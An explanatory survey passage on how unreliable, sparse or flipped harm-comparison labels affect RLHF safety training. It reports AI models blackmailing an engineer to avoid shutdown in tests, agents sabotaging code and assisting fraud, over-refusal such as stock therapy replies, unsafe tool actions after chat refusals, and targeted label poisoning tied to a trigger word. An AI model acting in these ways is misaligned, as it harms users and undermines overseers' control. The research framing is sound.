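Some people in PRISM rated the same response to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person's scores differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54. They judged that 25 of the cases reflected no real preference, 14 a preference made up on the spot, 4 a problem such as careless reading, and 1 a real but unsettled view.

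These cases don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The classification is also partly circular, because the finding that all 18 cases with generic content reflect no preference depends on assuming that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting.

PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts with similar meanings and found seven pairs. They considered three of these pairs equivalent:

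| Both prompts ask about | Average harm ratings | People whose two ratings differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app for security research | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

For the security question, many people changed their ratings a lot, but the changes cancelled out, as random errors should, and the averages barely moved. The reactor averages differ by 15 points, so collecting more ratings would not have removed the effect. One person rated one version 100 and the other 0.

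The reactor prompts arguably aren't quite equivalent, since one mentions ignoring alarms and the other suppressing automatic shutdown. One researcher made all the judgements about equivalence. The same researcher decided which prompt should count as more harmful in the four other pairs, and 7.9% of ratings clearly contradicted those decisions. Some of these ratings may have been reasonable. For example, one of the two prompts about self-injury adds that the user wants to avoid the risks, and a rater who doesn't believe such assurances could fairly rate that prompt as more harmful.

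### Are consistent raters stricter?

Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. If inconsistency were only random error, the two halves should have similar averages. They conclude that treating everyone's ratings equally makes the combined judgement too permissive.

This depends on how they measured consistency, and they didn't use repeated or reworded prompts for it. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated for each person and theme

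$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{variance expected in random sets of that person's ratings}}$$

A low value means that a person gives similar ratings to prompts on the same theme. But those prompts may differ greatly in harm, because Li, Mire and colleagues generated versions of each request that ranged from benign to clearly harmful. For example, five prompts about animals might range from training a puppy to poisoning a neighbour's dog. Someone who finds the whole subject alarming and rates all five near 90 would look more consistent than a better judge who rates the puppy at 0 and the poisoning at 95. The 13-point gap may therefore mean that people who judge by topic are stricter than people who judge each prompt on its merits.

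The other headline result is that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. An appendix explains that the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and counted ratings above 50 as "harmful". Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11. The headline figure is probably the sum of the two, which is 28 prompts, or 18.7%. The researchers didn't test removing a random half of the annotators, which would also flip some verdicts because many of the prompts are borderline.

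These findings are only indirect evidence about comparisons of harm, because both datasets consist of ratings, the PluriHarms ratings are of prompts rather than responses, and the wording test covers seven pairs. Comparisons should avoid one problem with ratings, because a labeller in a stern mood may score both responses lower but still rank them in the same order. But Ghafouri and colleagues cite classic experiments in which people chose one option and gave the other a higher number, so choices and ratings can measure different things. The repeated choices in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggest that comparisons aren't very stable either.

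### Four explanations for disagreement

Each of the main explanations predicts something different about a labeller who sees the comparison again, and about what happens when the developer defines harm more precisely:

| Explanation | The same person, asked again | After a more precise definition |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | Often changes, even on easy comparisons | Little improvement |
| No settled opinion | Often changes on hard comparisons | Some improvement, if the definition settles the matter |
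| Different readings of the question | Usually repeats the answer | Much more agreement |
| Different values | Usually repeats the answer | Disagreement remains, or labellers follow a rule they reject |

Inattention probably explains only some of the inconsistency. Two PRISM raters scored responses that merely repeated the user's message at 47 and 91, then scored the same responses much lower on another occasion. But careless clicking should affect easy and hard items about equally, and in PluriHarms only 5% of people gave very different ratings to the two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs, against more than 20% for the security and reactor questions. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks. They also found that demographic and psychological traits hardly predict who will be inconsistent by their measure, so it is difficult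 to screen people in advance.

The main evidence that some opinions are unsettled is that, when asked the same question again, people stuck to strong preferences more often than to weak ones. An unsettled opinion can still be informative. If someone chooses the friendly word over the stern note on three days out of four, the Bradley–Terry model can represent this as a score gap of about 1.1 points. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for weak preferences, but they object that the model would also fit a score gap to answers that depend only on the wording or the order of the responses.

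Asking labellers the same question twice can't show whether they interpret it differently from one another. A labeller who always takes "harmful" to mean "rude" will pass every test of consistency while answering a different question from everyone else. The best evidence that interpretations differ is the contrast between the vague and specific questions described earlier, though those studies also used different material. Automated judges also differ in how they define harm, even when the material is the same. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight measures of harmfulness to the same model outputs, and in one comparison the choice of measure changed which model appeared safer. The paper also reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that they often took their definition of success from an earlier dataset or tool without stating it.

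There is also evidence of real differences between people. In PluriHarms, people who had seen more toxic content online gave higher harm ratings, and people with more education gave lower ones. Personal traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the model allowed them to interact, while features of the prompts explained 27%. But traits are only a crude guide to someone's values. Stronger evidence is that safety models predicted a person's ratings significantly better after adapting to that person, which would be impossible if people differed only by random error. Some of this improvement may come from learning who gives high ratings in general, which would matter much less in comparisons.

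When labellers' values do differ, a single label hides the disagreement. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out that training rewards a decisive choice equally whether labellers mostly agreed or were divided. A comparison that splits labellers 51 to 49 can produce the same training example as one that splits them 99 to 1.

### Six sources of unreliable labels

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, scored HH-RLHF with eight leading reward models, then asked people to explain their choices on the data. On 39% of the harmlessness comparisons, most of the models' scores conflicted with the crowdworker's choice, compared with 21% of the helpfulness comparisons.

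They then drew 160 comparisons, half of them about harmlessness, with equal numbers from four levels of agreement with the reward models. Three annotators judged each one and wrote down their reasons. Besides picking a winner, they could answer "both are good" or "both are bad". From these notes the researchers identified six sources of unreliability, and counted them in three groups of problematic comparisons:

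| Source | All eight models and the new annotators reject the label | Both responses bad | New annotators disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken label | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Request that depends on personal taste | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful suggestions in both responses | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| False or irrelevant content in both responses | 9% | 36% | 4% |

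Only the first group is mostly mistakes. In one example, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. The chosen response suggests talking to the dog and letting it say what it needs, while the rejected response recommends a large dog bed. All eight reward models scored the rejected response higher.

Mistakes account for only 2% of the disagreements among the new annotators. Most of the disagreements came from differences in taste, in what the annotators were looking for, or in how much a flaw mattered to them. This fits poorly with the idea that each comparison has one right answer and annotators make independent errors in judging it. However, the percentages come from small groups that mix helpfulness with harmlessness, and they depend on how the researchers interpreted the annotators' notes.

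The new annotators agreed with each other more on the harmlessness comparisons than on the helpfulness comparisons, apparently because they so often agreed that both responses were bad. The original crowdworkers could not give that answer. If both responses described a usable way to cheat in an exam, they still had to pick one, and Yeh and colleagues think such picks were often arbitrary. People can therefore agree entirely about what is harmful and still produce labels that look like noise.

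A ranking can be reliable overall even when agreement on single labels is low. For *Ruddit* (2021), annotators compared Reddit comments by offensiveness in sets of four. The researchers split the judgements at random into two halves and computed a ranking from each, and the two rankings had a correlation above 0.8. Disagreement about two similarly offensive comments helped, because it gave them similar scores. This worked because *Ruddit* had several judgements of each set, whereas a typical pair in HH-RLHF has one label. The correlation shows only that the same mix of people would produce a similar ranking again, and people with different values might produce a different one.

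### Do judgements of harm run in circles?

A cycle doesn't require anyone to be confused. Take the user who wants to poison the neighbour's dog, with the rude refusal and the polite tip from before, and add a third response that politely recommends a painful shock collar instead. Three labellers care about different things:

| Main concern | Least harmful | Middle | Most harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
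| Worst possible outcome | Refusal | Collar | Tip |
| Tone | Collar | Tip | Refusal |
| Likely outcome | Tip | Refusal | Collar |

Each labeller ranks the responses consistently, but by two votes to one, the refusal beats the collar, the collar beats the tip, and the tip beats the refusal. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are all equal, so a reward model would learn that the three responses are equally harmful, though no labeller believes this. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that if every individual has a strict order, some reward model can reproduce the majority's choices if and only if those choices contain no cycle.

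One labeller can create the same cycle by switching criteria between comparisons. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built test data this way, using honesty to rank one pair and helpfulness to rank the next. Constitutional AI draws a principle at random for each comparison, which could have a similar effect.

Nobody appears to have measured how often people's comparisons of harm form cycles. HH-RLHF can't be used to measure this because it has only one pair of responses per turn. Neither can datasets in which labellers rank a whole list of responses, since a ranking can't contain a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) suggests that safety belongs to the part of human preference that forms a consistent ranking, while style produces the cycles. This is a hypothesis behind the paper's method, and the dog example shows how it could be wrong when labellers weigh different harms.

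The available counts of cycles come from AI labellers judging things other than harm. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested judgements of long answers to questions and found cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Newer models have since replaced all three. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) had AI labellers compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Depending on the labeller, between a third and a half of the documents produced at least one cycle. Most documents produced few or none, but in the worst case 30% of all sets of three summaries formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from pure guessing.

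Those cycles occurred mainly where the summaries were similar in quality, which suggests noise in close decisions. *Who can we trust?* (2026) supports this explanation, because the AI labellers that its statistical model rated as less reliable also produced more cycles (correlation 0.90). But *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) shows that a model's repeated choices can also form cycles when they mix several orders that are each consistent, much like the three labellers above. More labels would help with noise, but a mixture would require separating the orders.

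AI labellers could make it easy to test whether harm judgements are consistent, because they can judge every pair among several responses as often as needed, but their answers would not show how consistent people are. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found that models' stated preferences depend on the form of the question. It recommends asking people the same questions to learn whether they are more or less inconsistent than models. For harm, this would mean showing people at least three responses to the same prompt, two at a time, and repeating some of the pairs a few days later.

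## What the comparisons do not cover

Even perfectly consistent labels describe only the collected pairs. *Coverage* is the range of prompts and kinds of response in those pairs, and either can have gaps.

If the prompts leave out a situation, the dataset has no comparisons for it. A dataset might contain a hundred requests for help poisoning a neighbour's dog, all short and in English. It might have no comparisons for the same request written in Portuguese, made after forty friendly messages, or given to an AI agent that could order the poison through a shopping account.

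A gap in the responses occurs when the dataset covers a situation but contains no good answers to it. For example, if every pair for a request to help hurt a dog compares a rude refusal with a polite tip on how to do it, the labels give no information about a response that refuses and offers to draft a complaint to the council.

### Why training finds the gaps

A reward model's scores are reliable only for text that resembles the pairs it learned from. Reinforcement learning often leads the policy to write other text, because it reinforces any high-scoring response, whether the response is good or the reward model has overrated it.

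Suppose a hundred kinds of response are equally harmful, so they should all score 0. If the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the highest of the hundred scores will be about 0.5 on average. If the standard deviation is 2 points, because the training data contain few similar pairs, the highest will be about 5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, labellers would then be expected to prefer this response to one scored 0 more than 99% of the time, and the policy would learn to write it, though it is as harmful as the rest.

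The underlying problem is that the reward model predicts preferences less well for the optimised policy's responses than for the responses in the comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls this a reward-model generalization gap. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower the score from a stronger one, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts. In a newer example, from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to score apologies highly, and the policy kept producing apologies until training collapsed.

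Anthropic's early reward models were less reliable for high-scoring responses, which Bai and colleagues attributed to a lack of such responses in the data. In one test, a reward model strongly preferred a fluent but wrong account of US presidential elections to an honest "I don't know". Researchers had written the wrong answer, whereas the training data contained only model-written text.

One remedy is to retrain the reward model as the policy changes, giving more weight to the pairs that most resemble the policy's current responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that this improved summaries and chatbot responses. But reweighting can't add kinds of responses that are missing from the data.

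### Therapy for every complaint

Earlier in Anthropic's 2022 project, many trained policies gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive. Bai and colleagues mention some that recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

The researchers compared the scores of the policy's responses with those of the responses in the comparisons. The policy's scores were well within the range of the data on helpfulness prompts, but at the upper edge on red-team prompts, where the data had few examples. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimised the policy for harmlessness and under-optimised it for helpfulness.

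The data contained few good responses to harmful requests after the first turn, because each conversation continued from the more harmful response. If a worker asks how to poison a dog and gets one refusal and one tip, the worker picks the tip, and the next pair of responses comes from an assistant that is already helping. The data included examples of what to avoid, but Bai and colleagues write that, beyond the first turn, their models never learned what a sophisticated response to a harmful request might look like.

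The researchers wanted the model to act more like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps trying to talk the user out of it.

The policy games the labels when it gives the stock reply, although the reward model may have scored that reply correctly. A flat refusal scores well on red-team prompts and is easy to learn, because the policy only has to recognise a harmful request. Responding as a negotiator would takes much more skill. Without pairs that compare a good negotiator's response with a flat refusal, the policy had little to gain from learning the harder response. The over-refusal in the HH-RLHF audit may have a similar cause.

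More harmlessness data of the same kind wouldn't have solved this, because a flat refusal is hard to beat when responses are compared only on harm. The team partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. This trained the policy more on being helpful but did not change the harm labels, and some of the behavior remained in later models.

Bai and colleagues planned to have workers choose the best response instead of the worst. But some red-team workers had already found it confusing to pick the least harmful response, because it meant rewarding the response that defeated their attack. The researchers said future instructions would need to address this conflict more clearly.

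To fill in the upper end of the scores, the researchers also collected comparisons of the latest policies' responses about once a week and used them to train new reward models and policies. In a test with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers preferred a policy trained partly on these newer comparisons. But both the test and the weekly comparisons covered only helpfulness.

Reward models from other developers showed a similar weakness three years later. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had five leading reward models and GPT-4o score several kinds of response to the same requests, including "partial compliance", which gives general information without usable details. Partial compliance often scored lowest among the alternatives to full compliance, while several models ranked a flat refusal first when the user had a malicious motive. The 480 people in the study preferred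 partial compliance to every kind of refusal. They liked full compliance even more, including when they were playing a malicious user, so their preferences don't measure safety. The study didn't examine the reward models' training data, so pairs missing from that data are only one possible explanation.

### Rewarding safe help

OpenAI tried to fix this by changing the reward. It had previously trained models such as o3 to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either comply fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how brittle this approach could be. o3 answered in full when a user asked for detailed calculations for igniting a pyrotechnic material, but refused to give the same information when the wording was slightly more suspicious.

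Their replacement, *safe-completion* training, gives each response a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and multiplies them:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A response can earn helpfulness directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and offering safe alternatives. With invented scores, four responses to the request for dog poison might compare like this:

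| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed method | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| "I can't answer that" | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Declines and drafts a complaint to the council | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Drafts the complaint but adds a vague hint about poison | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

The flat refusal is no longer an easy way to get a high reward. Because each response gets its own scores, nobody has to collect a pair comparing the flat refusal with the constructive one. The last row shows that a response with a mild violation can still win if the violation makes it helpful enough, although a serious violation gets no reward. Both scores also come from reward models, which can be wrong about unfamiliar text.

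Before the reinforcement learning, OpenAI trained the model on example responses that answered fully, gave only safe general guidance, or declined and suggested alternatives. It also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour around whether a response would materially lower the barrier to doing harm. The model still refuses users who state a harmful aim.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic and used AI graders. One comparison used two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. The other compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways besides safety training.

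| User's intent | Safe-completion against refusal training | GPT-5 Thinking against o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar safety, slightly more helpful | Safer and more helpful |
| Unclear, possibly harmful | Safer, slightly more helpful | 9 points safer, more helpful |
| Malicious | Similar safety, over 1 point more helpful on a 4-point scale | 10 points safer, more helpful |

In the controlled comparison, safety got slightly worse for malicious requests about illicit behaviour. OpenAI argues that the extra failures were probably minor, since unsafe responses tended to be less severe after safe-completion training. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses could do moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave unsafe responses less often on these prompts.

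OpenAI then had people compare responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers judged each comparison without seeing OpenAI's safety policy.

| Judgement | Refusal training | Safe-completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| More helpful than the other model's response | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

Reviewers also rated a third fewer responses as clearly unsafe in the controlled comparison, and half as many in the comparison of released models. The controlled comparison is the better evidence because it shows that changing the safety training alone made the model more helpful without a measurable overall loss of safety. OpenAI ran all these tests on its own models.

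### Longer conversations and other languages

Improving the rewards for familiar requests may not make a model safer in situations that the safety data does not cover. Developers rarely publish all of that data, so most of the evidence comes from testing finished models. These tests show where a model stops behaving safely. Missing training data is usually the most likely reason, but the tests do not confirm it.

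In the short conversations in its own data, Anthropic's reward model was slightly more accurate on the first exchange, and its accuracy stayed nearly constant after that. But models can do much worse when an attacker keeps going. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tested three open models on two harmful goals. Most responses were safe on the first turn, but the share fell as low as 15% in longer conversations. *SafeMT* (2025) found that models that handle both images and text also gave more harmful responses as conversations got longer.

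Training on longer conversations helps but does not stop every attack. In *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026), it cut the share of successful attacks on one such model from 48.92% to 28.06% on the SafeMT test.

Most open safety data are in English. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, turned 200 harmful English prompts into templates, translated them into dozens of languages and filled in the harmful terms again. The share of prompts that got an unsafe answer changed very differently from model to model:

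| Model | Original English | Translated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct | 0.0% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 13.0% | 5.3% |

An English test would have made Olmo look perfectly safe. But weak safety in other languages isn't inevitable, since Qwen and GPT-OSS stayed below 1%, and Llama did worst in English. GPT-OSS paid for its caution by refusing 32% of matched harmless prompts. (The translated prompts also contained new harmful terms, so language wasn't the only difference.)

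The researchers also replaced generic harmful terms with local groups, institutions or events and kept the rest of the wording fixed. Models failed about equally often, but fewer than half of the requests that got an unsafe answer were the same. Two test sets can therefore give similar failure rates while exposing different failures.

Other work looks for the cause inside the models. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that prompts in languages with little training data were only weakly connected to the internal patterns that models use for safety in English. This evidence is correlational. *MPO* (2025) measured how much more likely a model was to write a safe response than an unsafe one, and found that models were less safe in languages where this gap was smaller. Its method trains the model to match the gap in its strongest language when it responds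 in other languages, partly because preference data in those languages are noisy.

### When a response becomes an action

An agent can do harm by sending an email, moving money or running code, without writing anything that looks harmful. Comparing two chat responses doesn't show which of two actions is worse.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested whether refusals in chat carry over to actions. They gave five open models harmful requests as ordinary chat messages, then gave them matching requests with tools that could, for example, place a trade or change a student's grade. Short programs checked the models' tool calls for 20 forbidden actions, such as skipping a required authorisation. The last column follows from the other figures in the paper:

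| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe action after refusing in chat | Unsafe action after not refusing in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

A refusal in chat made an unsafe action less likely, but for Qwen3 the difference was small. Command R had the lowest rates of unsafe actions, mainly because it rarely used tools. It called one for only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. Adding safety reminders to the models' instructions lowered the rates but did not eliminate unsafe actions.

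The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of giving a model tools, because the requests with tools also named the tools to use and so were worded differently. None of the five models is a leading one in late 2026.

Missing training data may not fully explain these failures. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found that multimodal models also refused less often when they used tools. Showing them the original request and image again just before the final answer partly restored their refusals. Some of these failures apparently occur because a long series of tool results makes the harmful request less prominent.

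### A perfect fit with no effect

Collecting the missing pairs and training on them does not always fill a gap. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) describe a failed attempt in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*. Their small language model for Brazilian Portuguese complied with harmful requests, so they paired its harmful answers with good refusals and trained it on these pairs with DPO.

After training, the model refused none of 16 harmful requests that it hadn't trained on, and its answers to the training prompts that the researchers tried didn't change. The training had still succeeded by the usual measures, with accuracy on the training pairs close to 100% and an average score gap of 1.03 between the refusals and the harmful answers.

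Both can be true because the DPO score, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, measures how much more likely a response has become, not how likely it is. Here $\beta$ was 0.1 and the average score of the refusals was 0.85:

$$\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} = \frac{0.85}{0.1} = 8.5, \qquad e^{8.5} \approx 4{,}900$$

The refusals had become about 4,900 times more likely. The gap of 1.03 implies that the harmful answers had become about six times less likely. But a refusal that started with a probability of one in a billion would now have a probability of only about five in a million. DPO accuracy counts a pair as correct if the refusal's probability rose more, relative to its starting value, than the harmful answer's did, even when the harmful answer is still far more likely.

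Menezes and colleagues similarly conclude that the training measures concern two fixed texts, whereas the model's behaviour depends on the words it picks when it writes freely, starting with the first.

The test was small, and no refusals in 16 requests is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 19%. But two other attempts with different pairs also failed, including one with about 28,400 pairs on a later version of the model. Training that later version to imitate 1,539 refusals, mixed with helpful answers and general data, did work. It then refused 97.2% of 218 new harmful requests, up from 1–3%, and wrongly refused 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. The mix mattered a lot; in an earlier attempt where only about a tenth of the data was general, the model refused half of the harmless test prompts.

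Comparisons may work better once a model can already refuse. Neuwinger and colleagues first trained models to imitate refusals and helpful answers in many languages, then used DPO on those models' responses. For Olmo-3-7B, unsafe answers fell from 21.5% to 4.3% after imitation and to 2.9% after DPO. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 2.7% to 28.4% after imitation, then fell to 19.8% after DPO. The safety gains were nearly as large in languages that weren't in the training data, so developers may not need pairs in every language.

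A model can fit the comparisons better and still behave worse. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) split 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF into two halves. In one half, the model's predictions depended on the prompt to a similar degree for both responses, and in the other the degree differed more. DPO produced larger score gaps on the uneven half, but the models trained on it did worse on safety tests. The differences were modest for Mistral-7B, at 1.28 points on StrongREJECT and 4 points on XSTest.

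### Training on the test or on the reasons

Anthropic's Claude 4 models behaved badly in fictional tests where a model acting as an agent could pursue its goal by, for example, blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that the vast majority of the data used to make Claude 4 helpful, honest and harmless came from ordinary chats without tools. They think this gap in the safety data was largely responsible for the bad behavior.

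Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant faced a temptation much like the one in the test and didn't give in. This supervised training, which imitates examples and doesn't use comparisons, lowered the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests only from 22% to 15%.

Selecting the transcripts with the preference model from Claude's RLHF worked even less well. The researchers believe this model was poorly calibrated for such situations. If so, it had the same gap as the policy it was meant to correct.

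Training on transcripts with better explanations helped much more. The researchers generated new transcripts with temporary instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning, then removed the instructions before training. The assistant avoided misbehaving in both sets of transcripts, but in the new ones it more often discussed why. Training on the best version reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens (words and word fragments) reduced it to about 1%.

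The team then got the same result from only 3 million tokens of quite different data. In this "difficult advice" set, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice by chat, with no tools and no temptation of its own. Claude wrote the conversations and then revised each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution for the model. Without that revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the reasons themselves and how much from generally better answers.

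Training close to the test can also improve the test result without fixing the wider problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas resembling the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas. The two models differ in other ways, but the experiments on Sonnet 4 suggest the same problem. The model trained on difficult advice did better on a broader automated assessment than the models trained on imitations of the test.

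Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, this cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. They report similar effects from using the same prompts in reinforcement learning, but most of their experiments trained models to imitate examples. The results are therefore good evidence that the content of safety data matters, but weaker evidence about what better harm comparisons would achieve.

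For one change to the reinforcement learning, the researchers took existing chats in which a user made a harmful request, added descriptions of tools that the model didn't need, and wrote more varied background instructions. They left the users' requests unchanged. Models trained partly on these chats improved slightly faster on the agent tests, and the difference was statistically significant.

New kinds of failure keep appearing. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which frontier models acting as agents sabotaged code, assisted with fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers.

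## Flipped labels: random error and deliberate manipulation

A label flip swaps the chosen and rejected responses in a comparison, so that drugging the neighbour's dog counts as less harmful than talking amicably to its owner. The damage depends more on whether the flips are scattered or concentrated than on how many there are. Many reward models still rank responses fairly well after researchers flip 30% of their labels at random. But in another experiment, 212 flips among about 42,500 comparisons made a reward model favour the more harmful response to most prompts that contained a particular word.

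### Scattered flips shrink the scores

Suppose 90% of labellers would mark the friendly word as less harmful than the sleeping tablet, and random error then flips each label with probability $p$. The friendly word ends up as the chosen response if a labeller picked it and the label survived, or if a labeller picked the tablet and the label flipped. With a true preference of $q$, the observed preference is therefore

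$$q' = (1-p)\,q + p\,(1-q) = (1-2p)\,q + p$$

At $p = 0.2$ this gives $0.6 \times 90\% + 20\% = 74\%$. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry gap, $\log\frac{q'}{1-q'}$, falls from 2.2 to 1.05.

| Labels flipped | Observed preference | Learned score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 |
| 45% | 54% | 0.16 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

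The friendly word is still preferred at every flip rate below 50%. With unlimited data, a reward model would still rank every pair correctly, but with less confidence.

A flip rate of $p$ multiplies the distance between the observed preference and 50% by $1-2p$, and a smaller gap is harder to detect in a limited dataset. For close pairs, the number of labels needed to tell which response is preferred grows by a factor of about $1/(1-2p)^2$. This means roughly 3 times as many labels at a flip rate of 20%, 6 times at 30%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

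The RLHF formula divides the score $r$ by $\beta$, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so halving every score has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Because noisy labels shrink the gaps between scores, a policy trained on them will tend to change less, but in roughly the right direction.

Flips also add to the errors already in the labels. The agreement rate in Safe RLHF is consistent with labellers who are wrong 21% of the time. If 20% of such labels were then flipped at random, the same formula gives a total error rate of $0.6 \times 21\% + 20\%$, or about 33%.

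### Tests with random errors

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels at random in four preference datasets and trained reward models of several sizes on each. Besides HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, they used two general datasets, UltraFeedback and LMSYS. With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept this much of their peak accuracy:

| Starting model | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS |
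|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 350M | 88.6% | 92.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| TinyLlama 1B | 90.1% | 94.4% | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 78.9% | 84.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 92.7% | 90.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% |

The researchers call all four datasets extremely noise invariant. This overstates some of the results, because guessing gets 50%. If Llama 2 7B's peak accuracy on HH-RLHF was 73%, which is about what other reward models reach on the dataset's harmlessness half, keeping 78.9% of that would leave it at 58%. It would have lost about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. The chat version would have dropped only to about 68%.

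As the noise increased, the models became less confident, as the formula predicts. Their predicted probabilities clustered around 50%, and did so at lower noise levels with HH-RLHF and LMSYS than with the other two datasets. Shen and colleagues suspect that the HH-RLHF labels were already noisier. On UltraFeedback, the lower confidence improved calibration. The average mismatch between predicted probabilities and outcomes fell from 18.3 to 8.6 percentage points, presumably because the model trained on the original labels was overconfident.

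In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) tested how label noise affects a policy. To work with a known error rate, they treated the scores of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and corrupted the labels derived from them. They then used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter model on summaries and helpful dialogue, and measured how often its responses beat those of the same model before DPO.

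Below 30% noise, another 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. One would expect this pattern, since the number of labels needed grows with the noise. Training still helped at 45% noise, with a win rate above 50%, but did harm at 50% noise. Labels with that much noise carry no information, but training on them still changes the policy, and there is no reason to expect the change to be an improvement.

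Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of label error: flips that were equally likely for every pair, flips that occurred mostly in close pairs, and the mistakes of an imperfect scorer. At the same overall error rate, all three did similar damage. However, none of them targeted a particular subject, and the study didn't use harm comparisons.

### The same flips on one topic

Suppose that 500 of 42,000 comparisons are about poisoning animals, and that 300 of those 500 labels are flipped. The flipped labels are only 0.7% of the dataset, but within the topic $p$ is 0.6. A 90% preference for the friendly word becomes 42%, and the learned gap becomes −0.32. The reward model should now score the sleeping tablet slightly higher.

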